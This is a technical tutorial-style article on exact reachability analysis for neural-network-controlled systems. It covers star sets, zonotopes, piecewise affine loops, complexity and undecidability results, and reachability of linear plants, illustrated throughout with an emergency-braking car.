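# Exact reachability for neural network controllers: simulation-equivalent analysis and path enumeration

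## The verification question and the sets used to answer it

Exact reachability analysis is a technique of formal verification, which tries to prove that a system meets a written specification. It applies to control systems in which a neural network steers a physical process. A program computes every state that the system can reach within a fixed number of steps and checks whether any of them is dangerous. Such proofs are in demand because, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, learned controllers are hard to interpret and perform poorly in situations unlike their training, while engineers increasingly want to use them beside people. A program can compute the reachable states exactly for some of these systems, but for most it can only enclose them in a somewhat larger set.

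### A car that brakes

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, studied an emergency brake for a car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead. The state consists of the distance $d$ to the obstacle, in metres, and the car's speed $v$, in metres per second. A small neural network computes a braking force from $d$ and $v$ fifteen times a second. It has two hidden layers, with 50 and 30 neurons. Each hidden neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies the ReLU function, $\max(0,x)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A second network of 80 neurons converts the braking force into an acceleration $a$, which is negative when the car slows.

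The two networks together are the controller. The car is the plant, the physical system under control, and its equations are

$$d_{k+1} = d_k - \tfrac{1}{15}v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + \tfrac{1}{15}a_k .$$

The acceleration stays constant between readings (a zero-order hold). The plant and controller form a closed loop because the controller's output drives the plant and the plant's new state goes back to the controller.

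Tran and colleagues trained the braking network in a driving simulator, with a reward that penalised collisions and stopping too far short of the obstacle. In one simulated run, the car started 97.3 m from the obstacle at 25.55 m/s and stopped 1.88 m short of it after 128 steps, or about 8.5 seconds. The verification question is whether the distance to the obstacle stays above zero for the next $K$ steps for every combination of starting distance between 97 and 97.5 m and starting speed between 25.2 and 25.5 m/s.

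In general notation, $X_0$ is the set of allowed starts, $U$ is the unsafe set (here every state with $d \le 0$), and $K$ is the horizon, the number of control steps that the analysis covers. The reachable set $R_k$ contains every state in which the closed loop can be at step $k$, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. (The braking model has no disturbances.) One builds it step by step: $R_0 = X_0$, and $R_{k+1}$ is whatever one pass through the loop makes of $R_k$. The system is safe over the horizon if and only if

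$$R_k \cap U = \emptyset \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, \dots, K.$$

These sets record the state only at the sampling instants. Bak and Duggirala (2017), in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, called the union of these sets the simulation-equivalent reachable set. It contains every state that some fixed-step simulation reaches, for any allowed start and any inputs that stay constant within each step. It may omit states that the car passes through between sampling instants.

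The horizon has to suit the question. Tran and colleagues require the time left before a collision to always exceed the time that full braking would take. Since full braking from 25 m/s takes about two seconds, they want at least 30 steps. That would be too few to test only whether the car crashes, because a car travelling at 25.5 m/s without braking covers just 51 m in two seconds, and the obstacle is 97 m away.

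A computed set is exact if it contains every state that the mathematical model can reach and no others. The equations above move the car at its old speed for a whole step and only then change the speed, so they overestimate its stopping distance when it brakes. Under a steady deceleration of 12.5 m/s², roughly the full braking that Tran and colleagues assume, a car travelling at 25 m/s stops in 25 m. In the model it needs about 25.8 m, and an exact analysis gives the same distance as the model.

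### Tests, exact sets and over-approximations

Even many simulations can miss an unsafe state that the system can reach. Suppose the reachable set of a two-variable system at one step is a diamond with corners at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the unsafe states are those with $x_1 \ge 0.99$. The system is unsafe because the right-hand tip of the diamond lies in the unsafe region, but the tip makes up only one part in 20,000 of the diamond's area. Each simulation gives one point in the diamond. If these points are distributed uniformly at random, there is about a 95% chance that a thousand simulations will all miss the tip.

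Suppose the diamond is the same but the unsafe states are now those with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$. No point of the diamond has $x_1 + x_2$ above 1, so the system is safe. But suppose the analysis stores only the smallest upright box around the diamond, the square from $-1$ to $1$ in both directions. That box has a corner at $(1,1)$, where the sum is 2. It therefore overlaps the unsafe set, and the analysis has to report a possible violation even though the system never enters the overlap.

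The box is an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If it does not intersect the unsafe set, neither does the true reachable set, and safety is proved. If it does intersect, the check is inconclusive. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) argues for tight sets because a looser enclosure makes verification more likely to fail on a system that meets its specification. In a closed loop, the over-approximation error also compounds, because each step starts from the whole box computed at the previous step, including any unreachable states.

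Simulation has the opposite weakness, in that it cannot exhaust the possibilities, though a violation it finds is a real violation of the simulated model. Industry still relies mostly on it, according to Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*. In *HyLAA*, their paper on a verification tool for linear systems, Bak and Duggirala praise simulation as fast, scalable and trusted, but note that it does not cover all initial states, inputs, disturbances and switches between modes of operation. The braking car's two starting values are easy to sample densely, but a fresh disturbance at each of fifty steps adds at least fifty more dimensions to search.

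An exact reachable set proves the system safe if it contains no unsafe states. If it does contain one, some allowed starting state and disturbances lead to that unsafe state, and an engineer can replay this counterexample in a simulator. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) calls the exact set intractable in general for nonlinear dynamics under a neural network, and instead computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each state variable, which form a box. Exact analysis first requires a way to store sets that doesn't enlarge them when the operations of the control loop are applied.

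### Star sets

A star set consists of a centre $c$, a matrix $V$ whose columns are the basis vectors, and a predicate, which is a list of linear constraints on the coefficients $\alpha$:

$$\Theta = \{\, c + V\alpha \;:\; C\alpha \le q \,\}.$$

Each point of the set is the centre plus a sum of multiples of the basis vectors, with coefficients that satisfy the constraints. The number of basis vectors need not match the dimension of the space. Any polytope, meaning a bounded convex region with flat sides, is a star set with the origin as its centre, the coordinate axes as its basis, and the polytope's own inequalities as its predicate.

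For an example small enough to do by hand, slow the car down and lengthen its time step to one second. The starts form a unit square, with distances from 2 to 3 m and speeds from 1 to 2 m/s. As a star set,

$$c = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad V = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad 0 \le \alpha_1 \le 1,\; 0 \le \alpha_2 \le 1 .$$

The loop first of all needs affine maps, $x \mapsto Wx + b$, since the plant's update and the weights of every network layer have this form. The rule is

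$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad V' = WV, \qquad \text{predicate unchanged.}$$

Leave the network aside for a moment and let the car brake at a constant 1 m/s². One step of one second then has

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad b = \begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c' = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad V' = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The square has become a parallelogram with corners $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. The four inequalities on $\alpha$ are the same as before.

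Next comes cutting the set with a half-space, the region $h^{\mathsf T}x \le g$ on one side of a line or plane. Substituting $x = c + V\alpha$ turns the condition into one on the coefficients,

$$(h^{\mathsf T}V)\,\alpha \le g - h^{\mathsf T}c ,$$

and this joins the predicate as one more row. Centre and basis stay put. To pick out the states within half a metre of the obstacle, take $h = (1,0)$ and $g = 0.5$ on the parallelogram. The new row is $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le -0.5$, and what remains is a triangle with corners $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,1)$. The coefficients still mean what they meant at the start, so the same row, applied to the original square, picks out exactly the starts that lead there: the triangle with corners $(2, 1.5)$, $(2,2)$ and $(2.5,2)$. Cuts of this kind are also what the analysis uses to split a set at a ReLU neuron whose input can be positive or negative.

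Finally one has to find how far the set extends in a given direction $\ell$. Again the question moves to the coefficients:

$$\max_{x\in\Theta} \ell^{\mathsf T}x \;=\; \ell^{\mathsf T}c + \max_{C\alpha\le q} (V^{\mathsf T}\ell)^{\mathsf T}\alpha .$$

The right-hand side is a linear program (LP), which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. Fast solvers exist for such problems. The direction $\ell = (-1,0)$ gives the smallest distance in the uncut parallelogram, because maximising $-d$ minimises $d$. For this direction $\ell^{\mathsf T}c = -1$, and the LP maximises $-\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ over the square of coefficients. The maximum is 1, at $\alpha = (0,1)$, so the largest value of $-d$ is $-1 + 1 = 0$ and the smallest distance is 0. These coefficients give the state, distance 0 at 1 m/s. With the original centre and basis, they also give the start, 2 m away at 2 m/s. If the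 unsafe set is $d \le 0$, that start is a counterexample.

A star set is empty exactly when no $\alpha$ satisfies its predicate, which an LP solver can also check. If the unsafe set were $d \le -0.1$, the intersection would require $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le -1.1$. Both coefficients lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is at least $-1$. The intersection would therefore be empty and the step would be safe.

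### Half-spaces and zonotopes

The older way to store a polytope is as a list of half-spaces. Cutting such a set only requires adding an inequality to the list, but applying a linear map $W$ to it is harder. If $W$ has an inverse, one can rewrite each inequality in the new coordinates, and the comparison by Althoff and colleagues gives an efficient rule only for that case. Network layers rarely have an inverse. The first layer of the braking controller turns 2 numbers into 50, and a ReLU that outputs zero flattens the set along one axis. Without an inverse, the usual method is to compute all the corners, map them, and work out the new faces. A cube has 20 faces and 1,024 corners in ten dimensions, and 100 faces and about $10^{15}$ corners in fifty. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) uses star sets for this reason. When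 the square of starting states passes through the weights of that first layer, $V$ grows from a $2\times2$ to a $50\times2$ matrix, and the predicate still has four constraints on two coefficients.

Zonotopes fail at a different point. A zonotope is a star set whose coefficients each range over $[-1,1]$ with no further constraint, and people usually call its basis vectors generators. It maps by the same two matrix products, and finding its extent does not even take an LP, because each coefficient can go to its own best end:

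$$\max_{x} \ell^{\mathsf T}x = \ell^{\mathsf T}c + \sum_i |\ell^{\mathsf T}g_i| .$$

The parallelogram above is a zonotope with centre $(1, 0.5)$ and generators $(0.5, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$, and the formula gives the same smallest distance, $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, but cutting off the part near the obstacle left a triangle, which has no centre of symmetry and so is not a zonotope. An analysis that uses only zonotopes must enclose the triangle in a larger zonotope, so it is no longer exact.

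One repair is to allow linear equations between the coefficients, which gives a constrained zonotope. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020) shows that a zonotope cut by a half-space becomes a constrained zonotope with exactly one more generator and one equation. *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* (2025) states that a set is a constrained zonotope if and only if it is a polytope, so constrained zonotopes can represent every star set with a bounded linear predicate. The two representations differ mainly in how they store the set. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) adds coefficients that take only two values, so that one hybrid zonotope can represent many convex pieces.

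| Representation | Affine map | Cut by a half-space | Extent in a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space list | simple only if the matrix has an inverse | one more inequality | LP |
| Zonotope | matrix products | result is generally not a zonotope | a sum, no LP |
| Constrained zonotope | matrix products | one more generator, one more equation | LP |
| Star set, linear predicate | matrix products | one more inequality | LP |

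In their survey, Althoff and colleagues give no closed formula for the intersection of star sets because they allow the predicate to be any condition. The simple cut above requires a linear predicate.

*Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems* (Duggirala and Viswanathan, 2016) first introduced star sets in their general form, as generalised star sets, for linear systems without a neural network. Simulations from the centre and from the tip of each basis vector determine the whole reachable set. In the paper's example, a car accelerates at 2 units from a set of starts around speed 3 and position 3. After two time units, the centre is at speed 7 and position 13. The centre and basis vectors are the same whether the starts fill a square or a disc, because the shape affects only the predicate. Bak and Duggirala extended the method to inputs that change from step to step,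 adding the effects of these inputs as Minkowski sums of stars (all sums of one point from each set). In 2019, *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, propagated star sets through the layers of ReLU networks, and the braking-car study of the same year connected such a network to a plant.

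## Which closed-loop systems allow an exact answer

Star sets represent polyhedra exactly, so an exact analysis is possible when the control loop turns polyhedra into polyhedra. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, and it may be unbounded. A map is piecewise affine if finitely many polyhedra cover its domain and the map is affine on each of them. The first step is to check that every map in the loop is piecewise affine, and that the start, disturbance and unsafe sets are polyhedra or finite unions of polyhedra. If so, every reachable set $R_k$ is a finite union of polyhedra that a program can compute.

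### Why the reachable sets stay polyhedral

The loop is a chain of maps, from the layers of the network to the plant's update. Suppose one map follows the formula $Ax+b$ on a polyhedron $P$, and the next map follows one formula on a polyhedron $Q$. The chain then follows one affine formula at those points $x$ of $P$ for which $Ax+b$ lies in $Q$. Substituting $Ax+b$ into the inequalities of $Q$ leaves linear inequalities in $x$, so these points form a polyhedron too. The whole loop is therefore a single piecewise affine map,

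$$x_{k+1} = A_i x_k + E_i w_k + b_i \quad\text{whenever } (x_k, w_k)\in P_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,m,$$

where $w_k$ is the disturbance at step $k$, which can take any value in a polyhedron $W$.

The rest is an induction on the step. The start set $R_0$ is a finite union of polyhedra by assumption. Suppose that $R_k$ is the union of polyhedra $Q_1,\dots,Q_N$. Then

$$R_{k+1} = \bigcup_{i,j}\,\{\,A_i x + E_i w + b_i \;:\; x\in Q_j,\; w\in W,\; (x,w)\in P_i \,\}.$$

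For each pair $(i,j)$, the conditions on $x$ and $w$ are linear inequalities, so they describe a polyhedron, and an affine map sends a polyhedron to a polyhedron. There are at most $mN$ pairs, so $R_{k+1}$ is again a finite union of polyhedra. This union is exactly the reachable set because every $(x,w)$ lies in some $P_i$ and every point in the union comes from a state in $R_k$ and an allowed disturbance. If the start set consists of $N_0$ polyhedra, $R_k$ consists of at most $N_0m^k$ polyhedra, many of which may be empty. Checking safety requires solving one linear program for each pair of a reachable polyhedron and an unsafe one.

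Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, proved the controller's part of this for a single ReLU layer. They sort the inputs of a layer with $n$ neurons into $2^n$ patterns according to which neurons are on. The layer is affine on the inputs that share a pattern, and those inputs form a polytope if the whole input set is one. In their braking study, Tran and colleagues added a discrete-time linear plant and obtained the exact set of next states as a finite union of stars.

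The slow car from the star-set example shows why one polyhedron is usually not enough. Suppose the car has the same square of starting states (2 to 3 m, 1 to 2 m/s) and the same one-second steps, but its controller has a single neuron, $a = -2\max(0,\,v-d+1)$. The neuron is active above the diagonal from $(2,1)$ to $(3,2)$. Below the diagonal the car coasts, and that half of the square moves to the triangle with corners $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Above it the car brakes, the new speed is $2d-v-2$, and that half moves to the triangle with corners $(1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,2)$. Together the triangles form an arrowhead that contains $(0,0)$ and $(2,1)$ but not the point halfway between them, so representing it exactly takes two star sets with linear predicates.

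### Applying the test

| Part of the loop | Passes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete-time linear plant | yes | $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k$ is one affine formula |
| Continuous-time linear plant under zero-order hold, at sampling instants | yes | for $\dot x = Ax+Bu$ and step length $h$, $x_{k+1}=e^{Ah}x_k+\int_0^h e^{As}ds\,Bu_k$ |
| Piecewise affine plant | yes | one formula for each mode, on a polyhedral region |
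| ReLU, leaky ReLU, saturation | yes | two, two and three straight pieces |
| Max-pooling | yes | piece $i$ is where input $i$ is the largest, and there the output equals input $i$ |
| Command chosen by largest output | yes, given a rule for ties | command $i$ applies where $y_i\ge y_j$ for all $j$ |
| Additive disturbance from a bounded polyhedron | yes | $w$ only adds variables to the formula |
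| Fixed delay | yes | the state also stores the commands still on their way |
| Recurrent ReLU network over a fixed horizon | yes | the network's memory becomes part of the state |
| Tanh or sigmoid neurons | no | they bend straight segments into curves |
| Nonlinear plant | no in general | products and powers of state variables have the same effect |
| Unknown constant in the plant matrices | no in general | it multiplies the state again at every step |
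| All instants of continuous time | no in general | the path between two samples is usually a curve |

A delay can be a fractional number of steps. If a command takes effect partway through a step, the plant runs first on the old command and then on the new one, and the next state is an affine function of the old state and both commands.

A plant that switches between modes allows an exact answer only if the timing of its switches keeps each update affine. The multi-mode linear maps in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) can change mode only at the end of a fixed control period, and exactly one mode is possible next. They can express the dynamics of adaptive cruise control, for example. If a plant switches when its state crosses a threshold in the middle of a period, the time of the switch depends on the state, usually through a nonlinear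 equation, and the update is no longer affine. In the systems that Xiang and colleagues studied, a signal selects the mode at each step. The analysis applies the selected mode's formula if the schedule is known, and otherwise applies every mode's formula and takes the union of the results.

When a controller picks the command with the largest output, the analysis needs a rule for ties, because different commands can send the system to different states. A ReLU needs no such rule because both of its formulas give the same value at the switching point. Suppose a car's controller chooses between braking and coasting, and brakes on a tie. Coasting then applies only where $y_{\text{coast}} > y_{\text{brake}}$, a strict inequality, which a standard LP solver does not accept. The analysis can instead maximise $t$ subject to $y_{\text{coast}}-y_{\text{brake}}\ge t$ and check that the maximum is positive.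 If the analysis allows both commands at a tie, the result is exact for a controller that may choose either, but an over-approximation for software that always brakes on a tie.

A tanh controller illustrates the rows that fail. Suppose the slow car starts 3 m from the obstacle at any speed $v$ from 1 to 2 m/s and brakes with $a=-\tanh v$. After one step, its distance and speed are $(3-v,\; v-\tanh v)$. The slowest and fastest starts end at speeds of 0.238 and 1.036 m/s, which average 0.637, but the start halfway between them ends at 0.595. The reachable states form a curve that contains no straight segment. Any polyhedron inside this curve is a single point, and the curve has infinitely many points, so no finite union of polyhedra can equal it.

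A nonlinear plant can do the same without a controller. With air resistance, $v_{k+1}=v_k-0.1v_k^2$, the starting speeds 1, 1.5 and 2 lead to 0.9, 1.275 and 1.6, and the middle value is not the average of the other two. An unknown constant can also have this effect, but only after two steps. Suppose the speed is multiplied at each step by a fixed but unknown $\theta$ between 0.5 and 1. A car that starts at exactly 3 m and 1 m/s is at $(2-\theta,\;\theta^2)$ after two steps, so its possible states form an arc of a parabola.

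The unknown factor does not prevent an exact answer if it can take a new value at every step. The next speed can then be anything between $0.5v$ and $v$, and these bounds are linear in $v$. More generally, the reachable set stays polyhedral when matrix entries vary independently within intervals at each step, once the analysis splits the states and commands by sign.

Continuous time also produces a parabola. A car that starts at 3 m and 2 m/s and brakes steadily at 1 m/s² has state $(3-2t+t^2/2,\;2-t)$ at time $t$. Sampling at $t=0$ and $t=1$ gives only two points, but the states between them form an arc of the parabola.

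Replacing a curved function with a piecewise affine one and treating the largest gap between them as a disturbance gives only an over-approximation. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) takes the same general approach to ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with a nonlinear plant and a controller that switches between networks. For nonlinear plants in general, in continuous time, the safety problem is undecidable whatever the controller, meaning that no algorithm can give a correct yes or no for every instance. If the plant's discrete-time update is a polynomial with rational coefficients and the controller is a ReLU network, Tarski's decision procedure for polynomial inequalities can settle safety over a fixed horizon, but it is far too slow for most practical problems.

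The specification can fail the test as well. The time to collision that Tran and colleagues check is a nonlinear function of distance, speed and acceleration. Some nonlinear conditions become linear after a little algebra. For a moving car, $d/v\le\tau$ is the same as $d\le\tau v$. But the condition that the car can no longer stop in time, $d\le v^2/(2b)$ for a braking rate $b$, has a curved boundary. The reachable sets are still exact, and only the last check changes. Because the safe states form a convex region, checking the corners of each reachable polytope is enough.

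### How hard one pass through the network can be

A system that passes the test has an exact answer, but computing it may take too long. Even analyzing a single pass through the controller is hard in the worst case. One basic problem is to decide whether a ReLU network with rational weights has an input that meets given linear constraints and produces an output that meets others. Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, claimed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

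Sälzer and Lange agree with the claim but found flaws in both halves of the proof, which they repair in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022). They published a shorter version of the repairs in 2021 as *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate. But they didn't bound the number of digits it might need, and without a bound, checking it may not take polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the neurons. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is affine and the problem becomes a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. This also gives the missing bound, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one of polynomial size.

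The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3SAT. A 3SAT instance is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true/false variables, some of them possibly negated, to come out true. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause without negations it computes

$$1-\max(0,\;1-x_1-x_2-x_3),$$

which is 1 if any of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if none is. A negated variable enters as $1-x$. With $m$ clauses, the results add up to $m$ exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them.

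But network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to exclude values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues tried to do this with $\max(0,\varepsilon-x)+\max(0,x+\varepsilon-1)$, which was supposed to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$ only when $x$ is near 0 or 1. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $x=0.2$ it equals 0, so the intermediate value gets through. Sälzer and Lange replace it with

$$\max(0,\tfrac12-x)+\max(0,x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12 = |x-\tfrac12|-\tfrac12,$$

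which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues repaired this half in a different way in their extended article of 2021. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number).

Small controllers can still be easy to analyze. NP-hardness describes how the difficulty grows as networks get larger, and the 3SAT construction needs a new input for every variable. Sälzer and Lange point out that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. A program can try every on/off pattern and solve one linear program for each. Twenty neurons have about a million patterns, which is manageable. The braking network's 80 hidden neurons have about $1.2\times10^{24}$, but the network has only two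 inputs, and most of these patterns cannot occur for any input. The running time of an exact analysis depends mainly on how many patterns do occur, and NP-completeness can't be used to estimate that number for a particular controller.

### Fixed horizons

Over a fixed horizon, safety is decidable if the matrices, weights and sets are all defined by rational numbers. The induction produces finitely many polyhedra, and a solver that uses exact fractions can check each of them. For a continuous-time plant, the entries of $e^{Ah}$ are usually irrational, so a program that rounds them to rational numbers gets an exact answer only for the rounded plant.

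The braking car has only two state variables. Such a low dimension rules out the worst case for a single pass through a network with a fixed number of layers, but not when the number of layers or steps can grow. In *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*, Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) studied continuous piecewise affine maps on the unit square and on unit cubes of higher dimension. They proved that deciding whether some trajectory from one polyhedral region reaches another within $T$ steps is NP-complete. They measure input size using $T$ itself rather than its number of digits, so a horizon of 50 has length 50. They leave open the complexity when $T$ is written in binary.

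The proof encodes the subset-sum problem in the two coordinates of the state. This problem is to decide whether some of the given whole numbers $A_1,\dots,A_n$ add up to exactly $B$. The first coordinate holds a position in the list and a running total. The second holds a string of base-5 digits, in which 4 means "take this number" and 1 means "skip it". Each step of the map reads one digit, adds the corresponding number if the digit is 4, and deletes the digit. The start region contains every possible string of choices, so some start reaches the total $B$ if and only if a suitable subset exists. Most points in the region encode no valid choices, and much of the proof is devoted to keeping their trajectories away from the target.

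A neural controller can also compute these maps. Any continuous piecewise affine function with finitely many pieces can be written as a maximum of minimums of its affine formulas, and a ReLU network can compute this exactly because $\max(a,b)=b+\max(0,a-b)$. If the plant's next state equals the controller's output, the closed loop is that map.

### Unlimited horizons

Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide safety for all piecewise affine loops. *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon, 1994) showed that iterated piecewise linear maps in two dimensions can carry out any computation. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a map reaches a given region could also determine whether any given computation halts, which Turing proved impossible.

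The usual encodings don't need jumps between the affine pieces, so the undecidability proof can extend to ReLU networks, which are continuous. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, store the tape of a Turing machine as the digits of two numbers and use only even digits. States that call for different instructions then lie in boxes with gaps between them. Further affine pieces can fill the gaps and make the map continuous, and trajectories that start from a valid encoding never enter the gaps. Bazille and colleagues state the undecidability theorem explicitly for continuous maps on a bounded domain and credit it to Koiran and his co-authors.

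Schilling and Zimmermann give a direct proof that reachability is undecidable for neural controllers. They start from two-counter machines, which are programs with two whole-number counters and instructions to add one, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Whether such a program ever stops is undecidable. The network takes the current line number and the two counters as inputs and returns their values after one instruction. It subtracts one from a counter $c$ by computing $\max(0,c-1)$, which keeps the counter from going below zero. The plant returns the command unchanged as the next state, the start set is the single point $(0,0,0)$, and the target is the program's stop line. A network with six hidden layers, three inputs and three outputs is enough. A single wide hidden layer also works if the number of inputs and outputs can grow with the program, but the loop then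 takes seven passes per instruction.

A program can still find any violation that exists by checking horizon 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. If the system is safe, the search may never end. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that such a search works for multi-mode linear plants, and more generally for any plant whose input-output relation a finite automaton can recognise by reading the digits of the numbers. The start and target sets can then be more general than polyhedra, such as the set of all natural numbers.

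Long-run behaviour is no easier to decide. A saturated linear system multiplies its state by a matrix and clips every coordinate to the range from $-1$ to $1$. It passes the test for exact reachability, but Blondel and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for all such systems, whether every trajectory converges to the origin. They proved the same for continuous piecewise affine systems in three dimensions. Continuity made this proof much harder than the earlier one for discontinuous maps, because a claim about every trajectory also covers those that start in the gaps between valid encodings.

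These results depend on unlimited precision or unlimited size. Bazille and colleagues also considered maps on the unit square that round each coordinate down to a multiple of $2^{-n}$ after every step. This leaves only finitely many states, so reachability becomes decidable even without a time limit. It is still PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, and the best known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

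Reachability is easier to decide for some restricted classes of maps, and for others it is unknown whether it can be decided. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) reports that the question is open for one-dimensional maps, even with only two intervals. In *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators*, Varonka and Watanabe (2025) studied the maps that update estimated values in a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making when outcomes are partly random. They proved that whether such a map takes one given point to another is decidable in any dimension if the target is not the map's fixed point or if the two points are comparable coordinate by coordinate. In two dimensions, the problem is decidable without either condition.

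For some controllers, an exact analysis can also settle whether the system is safe over an unlimited number of steps. If every state in $R_{k+1}$ already belongs to one of the sets $R_0,\dots,R_k$, later steps cannot add new states, so a system that is safe up to step $k$ is safe at every later step.

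## The plant's reachable set under every input sequence

For a system that passes the test, the analysis can begin with the plant alone. It lets the command take any value in a bounded polyhedron $\Omega$ at every step, whatever the state, and computes every state that some sequence of commands can produce. Disturbances go into the same input vector. Bak and Duggirala worked out the method for linear plants $\dot x = Ax + Bu$ with $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs. The result is the plant's simulation-equivalent reachable set. If it contains no state in the unsafe set $U$, no controller whose commands stay in $\Omega$ can cause a violation at a sampling instant.

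### Simulating the plant without inputs

Start with the inputs at zero, and write $\xi(x,t)$ for the state that the plant reaches from $x$ after time $t$. Linear plants obey the superposition principle:

$$\xi\Big(x_0+\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,\; t\Big) = \xi(x_0,t) + \sum_i \alpha_i\big(\xi(x_0+v_i,t)-\xi(x_0,t)\big).$$

Doubling a displacement of the initial state doubles its effect at time $t$, and the effects of several displacements add up, so Duggirala and Viswanathan's method can determine the whole reachable set from only $n+1$ simulations, one from the origin and one from the tip of each unit vector. The program records each simulation at times $h, 2h, 3h$ and so on. At step $i$, the simulation from the origin gives the centre of the star, and subtracting it from each of the others gives the basis vectors.

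These basis vectors are the columns of the matrix exponential $e^{Aih}$, so a program can also compute $e^{Ah}$ once and multiply by it at every step. Bak and Duggirala timed both methods on plants without time-varying inputs in *Verifying Linear Systems with over 10000 Dimensions*. For a model with 588 variables and 200 steps, the matrix exponential took 20 seconds and high-accuracy simulation took more than eight minutes. With 20,000 steps over the same period, the matrix exponential took 27 minutes and simulation took 20 minutes. Each extra step requires another product of two large matrices in the matrix exponential method, whereas a simulation passes through the intermediate times anyway.

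### Adding the inputs

If the input stays at $u_i$ during a step of length $h$, the next state is

$$x_{i+1} = e^{Ah}x_i + G(A,h)\,B\,u_i, \qquad G(A,h)=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\frac{A^j h^{j+1}}{(j+1)!} = hI+\frac{h^2}{2}A+\frac{h^3}{6}A^2+\cdots$$

The series is the term-by-term integral of $e^{As}$ from $0$ to $h$, and it works even if $A$ has no inverse. For a car with $\dot d=-v$ and $\dot v=a$, $A^2=0$, so the series stops after two terms. One step at acceleration $a$ then changes the distance by $-hv-\tfrac{h^2}{2}a$. The braking model's simpler equations leave out the $-\tfrac{h^2}{2}a$ term.

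Let $S = G(A,h)B\Omega$ be the set of displacements that one step's input can cause, and let $F_i$ be the set of states reachable at step $i$ under free inputs. Any state in $F_i$ can occur together with any input in $\Omega$, so the next set is a Minkowski sum, $F_{i+1}=e^{Ah}F_i\oplus S$. Written out from the start, this becomes

$$F_i = e^{Aih}X_0 \,\oplus\, e^{A(i-1)h}S \,\oplus\, \cdots \,\oplus\, e^{Ah}S \,\oplus\, S .$$

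The last term is the effect of the newest input. The effect of the oldest input has passed through $i-1$ further steps of the plant. Every term is a star that moves under the plant's dynamics, so the simulations above are enough to compute them all.

The sum of two stars is simple to form. If one has centre $c$, basis $V$ and predicate $P$, and the other has $c'$, $V'$ and $P'$, then

$$\text{centre } c+c', \qquad \text{basis } [\,V \;\; V'\,], \qquad \text{predicate } P(\alpha)\wedge P'(\alpha').$$

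Each point of the sum has the form $c+V\alpha+c'+V'\alpha'$, where $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ each satisfy their own constraints, and the new star contains exactly these points. Half-space lists are poorly suited to this operation because the sum of two high-dimensional polytopes can have an enormous number of faces. Earlier tools therefore used zonotopes or support functions. A support function gives how far a set extends in a given direction.

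The linear program grows with every step. For a plant with $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs, *BDD for Complete Characterization of a Safety Violation in Linear Systems* (Goyal, Bergman and Duggirala, 2023) counts $n+jm$ basis vectors after $j$ steps, each with its own coefficient. If each input has a lower and an upper bound, the predicate gains $2jm$ constraints over those steps. A plant with 271 state variables and three inputs has 12,271 coefficients after 4,000 steps. Most entries of the constraint matrix are zero, though, and each step adds the same number of nonzero entries, which helps solvers that store only the nonzero ones.

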